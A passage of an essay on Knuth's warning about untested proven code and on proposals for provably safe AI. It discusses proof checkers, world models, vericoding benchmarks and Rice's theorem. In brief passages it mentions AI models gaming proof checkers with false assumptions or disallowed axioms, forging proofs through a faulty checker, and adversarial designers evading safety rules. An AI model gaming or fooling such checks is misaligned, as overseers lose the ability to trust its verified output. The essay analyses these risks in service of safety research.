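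Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert's latest development version and could no longer make it produce wrong code. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of their bug reports. Lipton's blog reported the finding in a 2019 post, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, forty years after he and his co-authors had predicted that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

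### How far the sentence carries the argument

Knuth's sentence alone does not show that proofs aren't worth the trouble. That conclusion also requires the premise that proving a program does little to stop it failing. CompCert is strong evidence against that premise, at least for the parts the proof covers, and Knuth's sentence does not support it, since he was not reporting a bug.

Knuth's sentence is a good argument for running a program after proving it, and the cases above suggest aiming the tests at the specification, the code that connects the proved part to everything else, and the tools. It is also a good argument for keeping safeguards. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, who had left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. Even a Euclid program with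 a perfect proof would have needed those provisions if the disk filled up.

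## The sentence and the case for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to deploy powerful AI only with formal proofs that it, or the system around it, meets safety requirements. They call this *provably safe AI*. Knuth's sentence looks like an obvious objection, but hardly anyone in the debate seems to have used it as one.

### Who quotes Knuth

The clearest direct use of Knuth's sentence is in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016). He argued that every proof needs a checker, that the checker may have faults, and that whoever checks the checker may have faults too, so confidence can approach certainty but never reach it. He ended that argument with "Knuth's famous warning" and went on to apply it to software and AI. The warning fits the argument only loosely, because Knuth was writing about code he hadn't run yet. Running that code would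 have helped, but running a program doesn't remove the need to check each checker.

Gwern Branwen put the sentence at the head of a section called "Untrustworthy Proofs" in the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. The essay asks how sure anyone can be that a catastrophe won't happen. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The mistakes alone then contribute

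1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times the calculated figure.

Branwen's evidence about mathematicians is more reassuring than the epigraph. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Branwen concludes that the proofs are usually wrong and the results usually right. This is little comfort to programmers, because a program has to be right in every detail.

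The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made a similar point in 2013 without quoting Knuth. According to its post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an AI design that has been proved correct "might work", and one that hasn't "definitely won't". The post takes its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could break the system much more easily. Rabin's proof was sound, but it assumed a weaker attacker than real ones.

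No one is known to have quoted Knuth's sentence in the debate over provably safe AI since 2023, but participants argue in their own terms about the same gap between proving that a system is correct and knowing that it works.

### Why testing may not be enough

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the best-known case for proof, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that only proof can protect people from an adversary who is better at finding weaknesses than the people who tested for them. The adversary might be an AI or a person using one.

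Testing works well when the inputs in use resemble those in the tests, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't. The bug in Lean's runtime, where adding 24 to a very large number wrapped around to a small one, affects only the 24 largest of the 2^64 possible sizes. A tester who tried a billion random sizes every second would need about 24 years, on average, to hit one of them. An attacker who had read that line of code would try the largest size first.

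A proof covers all inputs, whoever chooses them. Tegmark and Omohundro add that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Their example is a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. The plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs that pass this check, and similar locks on drones and DNA synthesis machines. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough". He meant making an effort, but the remark also fits Knuth's sense of trying code, which is running it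 to see if it works.

Machine checking also helps with long arguments. If a person gets each step right 999 times in 1,000, an argument of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of being free of mistakes. MIRI quotes a 2005 comment by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a formal proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten steps if the logical system is consistent.

An AI that can't prove a falsehood may still be able to get a faulty checker to accept one, as someone did with the forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, concludes that AI now generates so many proofs that most flaws will go undetected. The Collatz case is poor evidence for that, because another programmer soon traced the bug. But a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts more attention than a safety proof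 for an obscure piece of factory equipment, where a forgery might go unnoticed for years.

The other argument for proof is that some things can't safely be tried even once. Knuth could have run his code at no risk to anyone. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was asked by a colleague before an atomic bomb test to check calculations of the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he didn't know whether the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen would react were right, since nobody had done experiments at such energies. The colleague replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

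### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about an AI system in the world needs both the arithmetic and the physics. The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to state the physics as part of the argument. Hatfield-Dodds describes the proposal's three parts in a critical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). A *world model* describes how the AI's surroundings respond to what it does. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

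To see how the parts fit together, suppose a controller checks the level of a water tank once a minute and may switch a pump on or off.

- World model: with the pump on, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute. With the pump off, it doesn't rise.
- Safety specification: the water never rises above 100 cm.
- Controller: run the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 98 cm.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the level is at most 100 cm now. If it is below 98, it will still be below 100 a minute later. If it is 98 or more, the pump is off and the water doesn't rise. So in the model, water that starts at or below 100 cm never rises above it. The model leaves out rain, so a real tank can overflow if rain gets in, even though the proof is valid.

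The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this approach early. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) set out a research area for the agency, based on the view that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs may be the way to make powerful AI safe. In August 2026 ARIA moved the area into another, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA says the original remit continues in full, for both future programmes and seed funding, and that the move did not affect any active funding.

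### Weights, code and physical outcomes

How far Knuth's warning applies depends on what people are trying to prove.

One approach would be to prove something about a neural network itself. Its behavior comes from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, is skeptical of such proofs in his talk. Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic doesn't help, because computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, for instance, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 changes nothing. A proof that treats the weights as exact is therefore about a different network, which is the same problem as in the binary search example.

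Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They think the insides of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, and they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Knuth's warning barely applies to large language models yet, because nobody has proved that one is safe. Most of the evidence about their safety comes from trying them.

Proofs about AI-written code are much more practical. In a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed having neural networks discover algorithms and then write them out as verified programs. He said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out how to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him on board to steer. They would ask him to write the method as code, and then verify it.

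Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to keep beating explicit programs at the things it does best. He also thinks that a world with only AI "tools" would be unstable, because anyone can put a tool in a loop, ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer. In response to the first point, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. The 2023 paper contains some evidence for Hatfield-Dodds's first point, which is that neural networks translate better than anything people know how to program.

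Knuth's 1977 warning still applies to code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified at the German company secunet. The prover established 49,280 separate facts about the code. One component was for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer securely. SSH makes each encryption key by combining four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. Everything the prover was asked to check was true, but nobody had specified the order of the values. For this component, the proofs ruled out only crashes and similar run-time errors. The two sides also appeared to connect normally. The developers found the mistake by running the program with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, when the first encrypted message came out wrong.

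The most ambitious proofs would be about physical outcomes. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said verifying DNA as safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Such a proof would need a world model that covers what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body, and no one has such a model.

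Supporters reply that most of what they want is more mundane. For example, a machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens. Proving this is close to ordinary software verification, because the machine only has to compare an order with a list, but it gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list. Supporters also point to bridges, which rarely fall and for which engineers have well-tested design rules. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI.

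Critics answer that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a bridge that obeys every rule and falls anyway. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because hostile designers are the reason for demanding proofs. The bridge argument is much stronger when the aim is to prevent honest mistakes.

Knuth's warning is therefore most relevant to physical outcomes, but it is also hardest to follow there, because nobody should release a virus to find out whether a safety proof was right. People can still test parts of the world model. For example, the owner of the water tank can measure how fast the pump fills it and see what happens when the tank is left out in the rain.

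Some supporters now propose a smaller role for verification than the 2023 paper did. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes it as one more layer in a "defense-in-depth strategy", partly because of side channels, through which a physical device can leak secrets even if its program does not. Hatfield-Dodds holds a similar view, that verification belongs in a portfolio of methods.

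### What AI has changed

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark gave AI's success rates in writing verified code as 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The team collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and ran its experiments on those that passed quality checks. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. If the proof checker rejected the result, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts. The researchers also screened for cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false.

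These percentages count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. The tasks were typically solvable in under 100 lines. Dafny's lead may also be partly due to easier tasks. Its integers have no upper limit, while the Rust tasks involve machine integers, so a model working in Rust must also prove that nothing overflows. A Dafny proof using its ordinary integers would miss the overflow bug in Bentley's binary search.

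Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak. Another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

AI has improved quickly since then, although the 2026 results come from different tests and don't form a single trend. VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust problems, appeared in May. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports the best scores from its launch, when models had one attempt at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the descriptions but proved finished code correct only 14% of the time. By October, agents with several attempts were solving at least 93 of 100 tasks in Lean, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). One agent's perfect score fell to 89 under a stricter count that excluded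 proofs relying on disallowed axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof.

Whole projects are harder, because a change to one file can break proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent proved every specification in 27 of the projects. Newer models have since overtaken those it tested.

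Proofs are also taking less work to produce, which weakens the old complaint that proving programs is too laborious. Philipp compares about six weeks of work by a junior developer with six hours spent supervising an AI on a similar component. He says this single comparison is only illustrative, but even a much smaller saving would matter in a field where large proofs have taken years of work.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with deciding what to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt another team's method for generating verified code and ran it on a set of simple Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but about 95% of the accepted programs did not specify what their output should be, so Dafny had confirmed only properties such as that the program would finish. Their own system required every program to refer to a separate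 specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given.

AI can also help a little with specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program was wrong, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A proof of impossibility can expose a specification that contradicts itself, but not one that merely leaves something out, because that one is easy to meet.

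In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians have had an exact, one-sentence statement of the hypothesis since 1859, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be safe.

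### Is AI unverifiable in principle?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that better tools won't solve the problem, because no algorithm can certify that a truly general AI is safe. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do. By this theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

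No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. For any program M, we can build a second program that runs M in isolation and then does something unsafe if M finishes. The second program is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so a perfect safety checker could decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as Knuth did for P2 and CompCert's developers did for a whole compiler. Engineers also don't need a verdict on every program. They can run only the ones that come with proofs and reject the rest, including some that would have been safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can certify any fixed, finite system, but adds that in the worst case the search would take impossibly long. The worst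 case matters less when engineers can design the system with verification in mind.

The paper's other main result is that if a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether its next version will still be safe. Designers could restrict the rewriting, for instance by having the system install a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as sacrificing generality, and calls any system whose behavior has stopped changing "narrow". By that definition, a program that could do every job a person can would be narrow if it never rewrote itself, which is not what most people mean by the word.

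Insisting on proof still means giving up some systems that would have been safe and useful. How much is lost depends on how much of what people want from AI can be built in a form that allows proofs, and we can't learn that from a theorem about all possible programs.
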